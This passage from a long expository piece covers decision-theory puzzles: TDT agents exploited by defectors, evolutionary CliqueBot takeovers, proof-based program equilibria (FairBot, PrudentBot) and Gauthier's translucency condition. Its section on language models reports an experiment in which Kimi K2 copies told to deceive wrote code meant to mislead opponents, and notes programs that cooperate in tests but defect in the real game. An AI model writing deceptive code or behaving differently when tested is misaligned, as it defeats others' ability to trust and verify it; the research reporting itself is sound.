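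So a group that makes up 10% of an otherwise cooperative population should defect. Its members then get 5.5 on average, and everybody else gets 4.5. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in his exchange with Dai. He agreed that a small group might get away with defecting against a large group that it outwardly resembles but isn't linked to, if it could take the large group's cooperation as given.

If ten unlinked groups of equal size all followed this advice, everyone would defect and get 1. But groups that reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning are linked, and once they recognise this, they form one large group again and should cooperate. The decision to break away is itself shared, as Yudkowsky had pointed out about agents that add noise to their reasoning, so a small group's independence must come from something other than a plan to defect. He described this independence as a resource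 that agents might preserve but couldn't deliberately create.

Yudkowsky also wondered whether TDT agents could all defect if the share of cooperators fell below a set minimum. With a minimum of 95%, a breakaway group of 10% would get 1 instead of 5.5, so it would have no reason to defect. He was unsure whether this would work, because it again depends on whose policy comes first. The rule would also hurt the TDT agents if others defected without a plan. If 6% of the population defected by accident, the TDT agents would cut their own average from 4.7 to 1.

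### Defectors who arrive by mutation

Deterrence gives designers a reason not to create defectors, but it can't stop random mutations from producing them. A participant in the 2009 exchange imagined two worlds full of TDT agents, with a child born in each who looks like everyone else. One child is a TDT agent, and the other follows CDT because of a random mutation. Each child plays many prisoner's dilemmas with neighbours who don't know which theory the child follows. The CDT child earns about 6 a game, and the TDT child earns about 5.

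No threat can make such a mutation less likely. If the logical agents defected whenever mutants were present, they would stop the mutants from outbreeding them, but would get a payoff of only 1 per game themselves. A later commenter therefore thought that the right response depends on where the defectors came from. Defectors that arise by chance can't be deterred, and are worth tolerating while they are rare. But if someone planted them because they expected logical agents to cooperate, the logical agents have a reason to defect.

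This policy requires agents to know where the defectors came from, and the two cases may look the same from inside the game. Even if agents know, tolerating the mutants while they are rare lets them multiply until they are common.

2TDT-1CDT was the first problem on cousin_it's 2010 list of open problems in decision theory. Nesov replied that he thought the 2009 discussion had resolved it. In 2023, Dai answered that it was still open and restated it with a mutant. The mutant would want to be very careful not to become a TDT agent, hand its decisions to a TDT program or let its choices become linked to those of the others. Dai asked how people could know that they weren't in the mutant's position, but didn't conclude that the logical theories were wrong. According to Dai, Yudkowsky had also come to think that the problem might be real.

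### Responses since 2023

Dai included the population version in a list of seven unsolved problems that same year. One respondent thought the problem was not specific to logical decision theories, since it is always an advantage to know that one's choice is independent when others believe it is linked to theirs. Another compared it to deceiving people about one's source code. Dai answered that nobody in the example has a false belief, because everyone knows how many CDT agents there are and is uncertain only about who they are.

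Others questioned how closely the logical agents are linked. If cooperation depended on identical code, an agent with slightly different code might be free to defect, and the CDT agent's advantage would come from being different and not from following CDT. Dai replied that cooperation between logical agents would then have little practical use, because there is no reason to expect them all to run identical code.

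One respondent proposed a similar example, in which 99% of a UDT population is in blue rooms and 1% is in red rooms. The agents in red rooms might reason that they are a small group and defect, in which case CDT agents would do no better than these UDT agents. But an agent that chose its policy before learning its room would see that defecting only in red rooms averages 4.96, while cooperating in both rooms earns 5. The respondent accepted that UDT agents should cooperate unless they knew their rooms from the start.

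One can also describe the game without mentioning decision theories. Two groups of different sizes each choose the strategy that maximises their own members' average payoff. The larger group may cooperate for the sake of its own members while the smaller one defects and earns more. Dai objected that the two theories are not symmetric in this way. If two CDT programs face one TDT program, the CDT programs still defect, and the TDT program gains nothing by being in the minority.

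Another respondent asked whether a CDT agent could be sure that it follows CDT. An uncertain agent might realize by thinking that its choices are linked to other agents' choices, and so lose its advantage. Logical agents would not face this risk. A critic replied that following CDT is a fact about how an agent chooses, and that the agent can defect without considering whether it follows CDT.

The most detailed proposal came from a researcher working on agents that learn by haggling. Each agent begins by demanding the best outcome it could get, then gradually lowers its demand until some group of agents can guarantee all its members what they ask. The group then fixes its strategy while any remaining agents go on haggling. Three identical such agents would all cooperate in a three-player version of Dai's game. If two lowered their demands at the same pace and the third much more slowly, the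 two could settle on cooperation and leave the third to defect. A CDT agent could therefore turn itself into a slow haggler without giving up its advantage, so its wish to stay a defector would no longer be an objection to the general approach.

How fast an agent lowers its demands can depend on its prior (the probabilities it starts with), and no prior does best against every set of opponents. If all three agents lowered their demands at very different speeds, they might all end up defecting. The researcher compared this to playing chicken against a rock that always goes straight. Any sensible agent swerves, so the rock does better against it than a second sensible agent would, and no theory can avoid this. Dai answered that a rock isn't a decision theory, whereas a CDT agent is choosing whether to adopt a different one and has good reason not to. Dai found the haggling account plausible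 if the mathematics worked out, but thought it would be unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary.

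## Games of three, where knowing the opponents does not stop free riding

The logical agents in Dai's game lose to defectors only because they can't tell whom they are facing. In August 2011 the LessWrong writer orthonormal described a three-player game in which all players can read each other's source code, yet DefectBots, programs that always defect, still profit from TDT agents.

Omega draws three agents at random from a large population, wipes their memories, shows each the code of the other two, and asks each in private whether it cooperates or defects. If an agent cooperates, Omega makes three children for each of the *other* two players. If it defects, Omega makes two children for that agent. Children follow the same theory as their parent and join the population, but the players do not return to it. Each agent wants as many children of its own as possible and doesn't care about anyone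 else's, even those of agents with the same theory.

Whatever the others do, an agent causes itself to have two more children by defecting, so a CDT agent always defects and is effectively a DefectBot. But three cooperators have six children each, while three defectors have two. A TDT agent counts its choice as the choice of every TDT agent in the game:

| Other two players | Children if TDT agents cooperate | Children if TDT agents defect |
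|---|---|---|
| Two TDT agents | 6 | 2 |
| One TDT agent, one DefectBot | 3 | 2 |
| Two DefectBots | 0 | 2 |

It therefore cooperates exactly when at least one of the others is a TDT agent. Mixing strategies doesn't help, because the average always lies between the two figures in a row.

In the middle row, the DefectBot gets three children from each TDT agent and two from its own choice, or eight in all. The TDT agents know this will happen but can't prevent it without hurting each other, because each agent's choice applies to both of the other players. If both defected, each would lose one child and the DefectBot would lose six.

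### Why the two types end up in equal numbers

Let *x* be the TDT agents' share of the population. A TDT agent meets two others of its kind with probability *x*², one with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*) and none with probability (1 − *x*)². Its average number of children is

6*x*² + 3 × 2*x*(1 − *x*) + 2(1 − *x*)² = 6*x* + 2(1 − *x*)²

A DefectBot gets eight children if it meets two TDT agents and two otherwise, because a lone TDT agent defects. It averages 2 + 6*x*². The TDT agents' lead is therefore

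2*x*(1 − 2*x*)

which is positive when *x* is below one half and negative when it is above. TDT agents gain ground while they are the minority and lose it while they are the majority, so the population settles at half of each.

At that point everyone averages 3.5 children, compared with 6 in a population of only TDT agents, so the DefectBots reduce the TDT agents' reproduction by about 42%. orthonormal claimed a much larger reduction, saying that TDT agents would reproduce at less than 30% of the rate they could manage by themselves. This figure probably comes from a calculation in orthonormal's *Decision Theory Paradox: Answer Key* (2011), which finds that each type gains 5.25 children in an average game. That is 29% of the 18 children that three TDT agents have when they play together. But an average game at the balance includes only one and a half TDT agents, so each TDT agent has 3.5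 children instead of 6, which is 58% of the rate they could manage by themselves.

The answer key assumes that the population follows its average growth exactly, and states that this isn't a rigorous proof. Chance matters while there are few agents, but *Generalized Urn Models of Evolutionary Processes* (Benaïm, Schreiber and Tarrès, 2004) describes how, in randomly growing populations of this general kind, each type's share follows the average dynamics more closely as the population grows.

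The balance depends on the payoffs. Suppose a cooperator gives *g* children to each of the others and a defector keeps *k*, where *g* is larger than *k*. The same calculation puts the TDT agents' final share at

2(*g* − *k*) / (2*g* − *k*)

orthonormal's second example has *g* = 201 and *k* = 200. TDT agents still cooperate when one other TDT agent is present, for the sake of a single extra child, and each free rider collects 602. The TDT agents' final share is 2/202, so there are 100 DefectBots to every TDT agent. Everyone then averages about 200.04 children, against 402 if all were TDT agents.

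Making cooperation less productive can help the TDT agents. If *g* is 1.9 and *k* is 2, two TDT agents facing a DefectBot would get only 1.9 each by cooperating, so they defect. Three TDT agents still cooperate and get 3.8 each. DefectBots now never get more than 2, so the TDT agents take over the population. They end up with 3.8 children each, compared with 3.5 when *g* is 3.

### Larger groups

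Similar balances occur in the snowdrift game from evolutionary game theory, in which a few people have to clear a road and anyone can leave the shovelling to others. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024) analyses a version in which the helpers share the work. Helpers and free riders coexist, and the fraction of helpers at the balance is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the group.

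The same happens if Omega draws more than three players and each cooperator still gives three children to everyone else. Cooperating is worthwhile for a TDT agent if at least one other player is a TDT agent, however many of the rest are DefectBots.

| Players in each game | TDT share at the balance | Children each at the balance | Children each if all are TDT agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 3 | 3 |
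| 3 | 50% | 3.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 30% | 3.4 | 9 |
| 10 | 9% | 3.3 | 27 |
| 100 | 0.8% | 3.2 | 297 |

In a two-player game, no third player can free ride on the others' cooperation, and TDT agents drive the DefectBots' share to zero. Cooperation among a hundred players could produce nearly 300 children per agent, but free riding eliminates almost all of that benefit.

### How CliqueBots take over

orthonormal then adds a third type, the CliqueBot, which cooperates only if both of the others are CliqueBots too. It identifies them by their code. A CliqueBot defects whenever a TDT agent is in the game, so TDT agents treat it exactly as they treat a DefectBot. If the CliqueBots' share is *c*, the averages are:

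- TDT agents: 6*x* + 2(1 − *x*)²
- DefectBots: 2 + 6*x*²
- CliqueBots: 2 + 6*x*² + 4*c*²

CliqueBots take as much from TDT agents as DefectBots do, and when three CliqueBots meet, each has six children instead of two. They therefore average 4*c*² more children than DefectBots in every mixture.

The contest between CliqueBots and TDT agents is less one-sided. TDT agents do better than CliqueBots when *x*(1 − 2*x*) is greater than 2*c*², which happens when there are many DefectBots and few CliqueBots. This region covers about a fifth of all possible mixtures, although the answer key calls it tiny. The population can't stay there, because the TDT agents' share rises towards one half, where their advantage runs out, while CliqueBots replace DefectBots in the other half. Once the DefectBots have gone, CliqueBots have at least 0.875 more children each than TDT agents, whatever the proportions of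 the two.

Suppose that the three types start with equal shares and that everyone plays once per generation:

| Generation | TDT agents: share / children | DefectBots: share / children | CliqueBots: share / children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 2.9 | 33% / 2.7 | 33% / 3.1 |
| 5 | 28% / 2.7 | 18% / 2.5 | 54% / 3.6 |
| 10 | 3% / 2.1 | 1% / 2.0 | 96% / 5.7 |

The losing types keep growing in number because every player has at least two children, but CliqueBots multiply almost three times as fast, so the other types' shares of the population approach zero.

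The takeover is much slower when CliqueBots start out rare, because they gain nothing until three of them meet. If they are 1% of the population, a CliqueBot plays with two others in only one game out of 10,000, and has on average 0.0004 more children than a DefectBot. CliqueBots need roughly 60 generations to become the majority if they start at 10%, with the rest evenly split, and about 4,500 if they start at 1%.

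Biologists face the same difficulty when they try to explain how cooperation in groups began. *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions* (Boyd and Schonmann, 2019) models cooperators who give something up and benefit only if enough others in their group also cooperate. When cooperators are rare and groups form at random, a cooperator is nearly always the only one in its group and gets nothing in return. CliqueBots avoid this loss because they read the others' code before choosing.

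Rare cooperators can spread if they tend to meet their own kind, but Boyd and Schonmann show that knowing how often this happens on average isn't enough to predict whether they will. Suppose that 20% of the players a CliqueBot meets are CliqueBots, even though the type is rare in the population. If they come in pairs, so that a CliqueBot meets two others in a fifth of its games and none in the rest, it averages 2.8 children. If each of the other players is independently a CliqueBot with probability 20%, it averages only 2.16. TDT agents would average 2.8 in the first case and 2.48 in the second. They lose less when their own kind is scattered because they need only one partner to gain from cooperating.

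Strict cooperators also do well in some games that groups play repeatedly. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014) studies competition among strategies that react to how many group members cooperated in the previous round. The most successful strategy cooperates only after a round in which everyone cooperated or everyone defected. It can spread against constant defectors only once it makes up a critical share of the population, whereas CliqueBots can start from any share. But players whose memories Omega has wiped cannot use this strategy, because it depends on what happened in the previous round.

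### Children, descendants and shares

orthonormal asked why TDT agents lose in a game that looks perfectly fair to them, and gave an answer a few days later in *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (2011). The TDT agents wanted as many immediate children as possible, and they got them. orthonormal had then judged them by how well their type did over many generations, which they had no reason to care about. Several readers had already objected on these grounds. As one put it in effect, TDT agents would also make more paperclips if they switched to maximising paperclips.

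According to orthonormal, the paradox disappears if the TDT agents care about distant descendants. They will then cooperate only when both other players are TDT agents, so DefectBots can't free ride. Under this rule, each TDT agent averages 2 + 4*x*² children, and each DefectBot has 2.

In a population that is half TDT agents and half DefectBots, the stricter rule at first costs each TDT agent half a child, but it reduces the DefectBots' average by one and a half. The TDT agents' share then rises to 60% in the next generation, 72% in the one after that and 84% in the third. The number of descendants per original TDT agent changes as follows:

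| Generations | TDT agents tolerate one DefectBot | TDT agents refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 43 | 42 |
| 4 | 150 | 203 |
| 10 | 276,000 | 8,100,000 |

An agent that cares about how many descendants it has after three generations can do better still by changing its policy. It should refuse to tolerate a DefectBot in the first two generations and tolerate one in the last, which gives it 46 descendants. orthonormal notes that the strict rule is only a rough guide, and that agents may depart from it if they expect Omega to stop soon or if they discount the future heavily.

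The strict rule is also wrong for rare TDT agents. They hardly ever meet two of their own kind, so most of their chances to cooperate come in games where they meet one. At a 10% share, tolerant TDT agents average 2.22 children to the DefectBots' 2.06, while strict ones average 2.04 to the DefectBots' 2. Tolerance gives TDT agents more children and a faster-growing share until they make up about 23% of the population, so even agents that care only about the distant future should let DefectBots free ride at first.

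Strict TDT agents have at least a fair fight against CliqueBots, according to orthonormal. Each type cooperates only in trios made up entirely of its own kind, so whichever is more common has more children and takes over. A third kind of cooperator could give the TDT agents an advantage. If two TDT agents play with a program that always cooperates, they get six children each by cooperating and five by defecting. Two CliqueBots would defect and get five each. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* points out that CliqueBots do worse in more mixed populations because they treat every other type as an enemy.

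A commenter on the answer key thought that short-sightedness was only part of the mismatch. orthonormal measured success by the TDT agents' share of the population, and a type can have more descendants while making up a smaller share. The commenter called this a case of lost purpose, meaning any gap between what an agent is told to want and what counts as winning. In the three-generation example, agents that tolerate a DefectBot in the last generation do better on descendants, with 46 each, and end up as 69% of the population. Agents that refuse throughout have 42 descendants each but do better on share, ending up as 84% of the population.

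The claim that short-sighted agents would tolerate DefectBots also has a problem. Omega draws three players at a time and returns their children before drawing the next three, so, as the commenter Douglas Knight pointed out, an agent still waiting for its turn may meet the children of earlier players. If it wants many children, it wants few DefectBots around when it is drawn, and the policy it shares with the other TDT agents affects how many there are. To work out the best policy, one then has to forecast the whole population and specify exactly how much the agent values each additional child. orthonormal accepted that the simple calculation wasn't enough. That calculation does hold if everyone in a generation plays before any children join the population.

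Another commenter noticed that the same reasoning could lead TDT agents to increase the number of some opponents. If the population included programs that always cooperate, TDT agents might keep them numerous to exploit them, even if that left fewer TDT agents. The commenter hadn't worked the example through, and orthonormal doubted that anyone could arrange both the favourable opponents and the chance to exploit them.

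Making the agents care about later generations answers the complaint that TDT fails by its own standards in the evolutionary contest, but only by changing the payoffs, as in Dai's game. Such agents count a DefectBot's eight children as a harm, because their own descendants will have to play against those children. Two TDT agents facing a DefectBot are therefore no longer choosing between payoffs of three and two.

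The original payoffs return if Omega hands out something that doesn't reproduce. Suppose each cooperator earns $3 for each of the other players, each defector earns $2 for itself, and the agents want only money. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* acknowledges that the tolerant policy is then best in the long run as well. Two TDT agents who meet a DefectBot still get $3 each while it gets $8. They know it is a DefectBot and could eliminate its lead by defecting, at a loss of $1 each, but, as in Problem 1, agents that want only money won't pay to hold a rival back.

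## Recognising opponents by reading their code

In orthonormal's three-player game, two TDT agents couldn't punish a DefectBot without hurting each other, but in a two-player game a cooperator can refuse a defector without harming anyone else. Suppose the players in Dai's three-program game could read each other's code before choosing. Each TDT program would get 5 against the other TDT program and 1 against the CDT program, for an average of 3, while the CDT program would get 1 every time. If a fraction *x* of a large population were logical agents, they would average 1 + 4*x* and the CDT agents would average 1, so defectors could never outgrow them. But someone still has to write a program that can tell which opponents to cooperate with, and those opponents may base their own choices on its code.

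### Cooperating only with an exact copy

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard 1988) described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee had independently found the same solution in an unpublished 1984 paper. Later writers call the program CliqueBot. Howard imagined a tournament between five CliqueBots and five DefectBots, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Each program plays each of the other nine once. A CliqueBot scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13, and a DefectBot scores 9.

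A program can't contain a complete copy of itself to compare with its opponent, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solved this by writing the instructions twice, once as commands and once as quoted text. The commands check that the first part of the opponent's code matches the quoted text and that the rest is the same text in quotation marks, so only a program with exactly this form passes. Howard's BASIC version has 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and a final "END" line.

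In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) built a general theory on this idea. Each player submits a program that can read the others, and the programs then play the game. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others stay the same. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium because, with Dai's payoffs, each gets 5, and a player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1. Even a follower of CDT would submit CliqueBot if it expected the other player to do so, because its submission causes the other program's response.

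Two DefectBots are also a program equilibrium, and there are many others. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. In Dai's game that minimum is 1. So in one equilibrium, one player always cooperates, the other defects 80% of the time, and any change to either program triggers defection. The first player averages 1 and the second 5.8. The first player is exploited, since the second player's lead depends on the first's cooperation, but the first can't gain by changing its program.

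CliqueBot recognises only its own text. Howard noted that adding a few spaces to one line, and to the matching line of data, produces a second program that also recognises itself. The two versions defect against each other. Howard's CliqueBot and McAfee's would do the same, because McAfee's was a formula in a different formal language. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, points out that two designers therefore have to agree on the exact code beforehand. A program could carry a list of acceptable opponents, but its designer would have to foresee each of them.

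Howard suggested comparing only the part of the code that decides how to play the prisoner's dilemma, so that programs could differ in everything else. Nakayama generalised the test so that a program recognises a whole family of similar programs. Both proposals let a program recognise more opponents, but recognition still depends on what an opponent's code looks like rather than on what it will do.

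### Cooperating with whatever provably cooperates

If two programs each try to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes, because each waits for the other's result. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. The paper's FairBot program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for the proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about what a program will do and about what PA itself can prove, because programs and proofs can both be coded as numbers.

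Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, and mutual defection looks just as consistent with that rule. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if PA can prove S, then S is true" for some statement S, then PA can prove S itself.

If PA could prove that both FairBots cooperate, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate. PA can prove this implication from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

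The proof of Löb's theorem shows how they avoid waiting for each other forever. Applied to the FairBots, it goes as follows.

1. Let L be the sentence "if PA can prove L, then both FairBots cooperate". A sentence can refer to itself in this way by much the same trick as Howard's program.
2. Suppose PA can prove L. Then PA can also prove that it can prove L, by checking the proof. Together these give a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
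3. The FairBots would find that proof and cooperate. So if PA can prove L, both FairBots cooperate.
4. This is exactly what L asserts. PA can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself, so it has now proved L. By step 2, it can also prove that both FairBots cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs, for example because their designers used different programming languages or gave them somewhat different axioms.

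Two FairBots cooperate because each tries to prove that the other will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse program, CupodBot, which cooperates *unless* it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other. When a CupodBot meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length, the CupodBot cooperates and the FairBot defects. This had been an open problem, but the solution is short. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and vice versa. The proof system treats the two words alike, so the swap must also reverse what each program does. The two programs therefore make opposite choices when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

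### PrudentBot and the table of outcomes

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. With Dai's payoffs, it gets 5 when it could have had 6 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake and illustrate it with a cold virus. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect their friends. The virus could "defect" by mutating into a strain that puts its host in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it predictably won't. This has the form of a prisoner's dilemma against a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks they should repay the virus by spreading it. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and respond to it, or if the host cared about the virus.

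Their PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test. Some test of this kind is necessary, since Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this proof-based type considers only how its opponent acts towards it, and cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

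PrudentBot needs a stronger set of axioms for its second proof. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. DefectBot always defects, so such a proof would make PA inconsistent, but PA can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that PA is consistent. Without it, two PrudentBots would not cooperate.

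The table gives the row program's payoff against each opponent, using Dai's numbers. The payoff is 5 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 6 if only the opponent cooperates, and 0 if only the row program cooperates. The last column is the row program's average payoff in a population with equal shares of all five programs.

| | DefectBot | CooperateBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Average |
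|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| CooperateBot | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| CliqueBot | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| FairBot | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.6 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as every other program against every opponent except CliqueBot, which cooperates only with other CliqueBots. In a population of only these two types, the more common type scores higher.

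Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Every program in the table except CooperateBot qualifies, provided PA proves only true statements. An unexploitable program never scores less than its opponent in a two-player match, but it can still score poorly. DefectBot is unexploitable and ties for the lowest average.

Small changes to what a program proves can make it exploitable. JustBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate *with FairBot*. It acts exactly like FairBot against all the proof-based programs that Barasz and colleagues study. But if a program cooperated with FairBot's exact code and defected against everything else, JustBot would cooperate with that program and get 0.

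### The cost of looking for proofs

FairBot as described may have to search forever, so a usable version has to stop at some maximum proof length. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length implies that two such FairBots cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding the required limit as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to confirm that the limited FairBots cooperate. They proved what the programs would do because running the searches would be impractical.

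The limit on proof length may stop PrudentBot from cooperating with FairBot and with other PrudentBots. To cooperate, it has to prove that its opponent would search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and find none. Proving that a search up to a given length fails may take a proof longer than that length, and nobody knows whether it does. Duclaux and colleagues show that if the proof is too long, PrudentBot defects against both opponents. PrudentBot's average in the table would then drop from 3.6 to 2.0 and FairBot's from 3.4 to 2.6, leaving CliqueBot in the lead with 2.8.

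Programs can simulate each other instead of searching for proofs, if something stops the simulations from going on forever. The program in Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating and all the others copy it. With ε at 1%, this takes about a hundred runs on average. The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. It is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time and averages 0.99 to DefectBot's 1.05. But as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, programs of this kind respond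 identically to any two opponents that behave identically, so extra spaces in an opponent's code make no difference.

### Hidden code and third players

All these programs rely on seeing the code their opponent will run. If an opponent shows FairBot one program and runs another, FairBot's proof is about the wrong program. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial, and LaVictoire and colleagues say that such access would be unusual even among artificial agents.

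Duclaux and colleagues consider games in which each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever choice the player wants. They prove that if each player submits a single definite program, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. This applies when players can only test each other's programs on sample inputs and the programs can distinguish the tests from the real game, because a program can then cooperate in every test and defect in the real game.

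Reading code also helps less when there are more players. Tennenholtz's theorem covers any number of them, because everyone can submit the same program, which punishes whoever submits a different one. The threat deters designers from deviating, but punishing a DefectBot that is already in the population can still hurt other cooperators. Barasz and colleagues leave games with more than two players as an open problem. In their example, three programs must divide a prize and get nothing unless a majority agrees on the split. Any two can form a majority without the third, and reading the code doesn't determine which two will.

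### Language models as readers of code

Programs that analyse code have done poorly in practice. In a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code, such analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). Language models offer a less rigid way to read code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters, which judge what an opponent's code means without a formal proof.

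Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models can do this. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by their names. But the task was easier than FairBot's, because the opponent was fixed and didn't read any code. A program that relied on guesses of this quality would sometimes cooperate with a defector, so it could be exploited.

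In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other over ten rounds. The copies then saw the results and their opponent's code and rewrote their programs, ten times in all. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive copies wrote code meant to mislead its readers but did not substantially outscore their opponents. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first game and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models soon settled on variants of tit for tat, which need only the opponent's past moves. A one-shot game has no past moves, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would write programs that cooperate based on the code alone.

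In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model reads both and decides what each one implies. Two strategies that promise cooperation on similar conditions should then recognise each other even if their wording differs. CliqueBot cannot do this because it recognises only exact copies of its own code.

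## Recognising opponents by imperfect signals, and what simulated populations show

People can often guess whom to trust, even though they can't read each other's source code. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier worked out how accurate such guesses must be for cooperation to be worthwhile in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier asks whether someone should want to be a straightforward maximiser or a constrained maximiser. A straightforward maximiser makes the best reply to whatever he expects others to do, so he defects, as a CDT agent does. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else.

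Esmaeili (2021) explains in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* that a straightforward maximiser does better than a constrained one if dispositions are invisible to others, but loses this advantage if they are fully visible. Gauthier thought that real people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their disposition better than chance but not with certainty.

Let *x* be the constrained maximisers' share of the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *r* the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for her own kind and cooperates with him. The payoffs are *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* as before, so everyone can count on *P*, the payoff for mutual defection, unless something else happens. The averages are:

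- Constrained maximisers: *P* + *xp*(*R* − *P*) − (1 − *x*)*r*(*P* − *S*)
- Straightforward maximisers: *P* + *xr*(*T* − *P*)

Constrained maximisers do better when

*p*/*r* > (*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*) + ((1 − *x*)/*x*) × (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *P*)

The first term compares what a cheat gains with what two cooperators gain. The second covers the cooperators' losses to cheats, which matter more when cheats are common. The table shows the ratio that *p*/*r* has to exceed with two of the earlier sets of payoffs:

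| Constrained maximisers' share | Topper's payoffs (10, 7, 4, 1) | Dai's payoffs (6, 5, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Gauthier argues that someone who keeps losing by constraining herself is mistaken in failing to develop the ability to tell who is sincere, and that her losses don't show constraint to be irrational. He also argues that she should accept only nearly fair terms, because if others know that she will cooperate on any terms better than universal defection, they will offer her terms that are barely better.

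Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers and can therefore treat *x* as given. If everyone is choosing a disposition, *x* depends on what they choose. Suppose that *p* is three times *r* and the payoffs are Topper's. Each person should then choose whichever disposition, constrained or straightforward maximisation, they expect most people to have. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, and the condition doesn't settle which one people should have.

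### When logical agents should trust a signal

The same approach works for logical agents that get an imperfect signal of their opponent's type. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*. With Topper's payoffs, *b* is 6, *c* is 3, and each player gets 4 when both defect. A logical agent cooperates only when its opponent appears to be another logical agent. It recognises a logical agent with probability *p* and mistakes a defector for one with probability *r*.

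Two logical agents judge each other separately, so one may cooperate while the other defects by mistake. Gauthier left such accidents out of his calculation, and Franssen put them in. With these payoffs they make no difference on average, because an agent is as likely to gain from another's mistake as to lose by it. Measured from the mutual-defection payoff, the averages are:

- Logical agents: *xp*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *x*)*rc*
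- Defectors: *xrb*

Logical agents outscore defectors when

*x* > *rc* / ((*b* − *c*)(*p* − *r*))

which is Gauthier's condition rearranged. But logical agents, as before, compare cooperating with defecting as a group, which would leave everyone at zero on this scale. Cooperating on the signal is better when

*x* > *rc* / ((*b* − *c*)*p* + *rc*)

This threshold is always lower than the one for outscoring defectors. Between the two thresholds, logical agents cooperate because it benefits them, but defectors score higher.

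There is also a share above which logical agents do better to ignore the signal and cooperate with everyone. When nearly all opponents are logical agents, an opponent that looks like a defector is probably a logical agent that the signal has misidentified. Cooperating with everyone gains (1 − *p*)(*b* − *c*) against each logical agent and loses (1 − *r*)*c* against each defector, so it is better when

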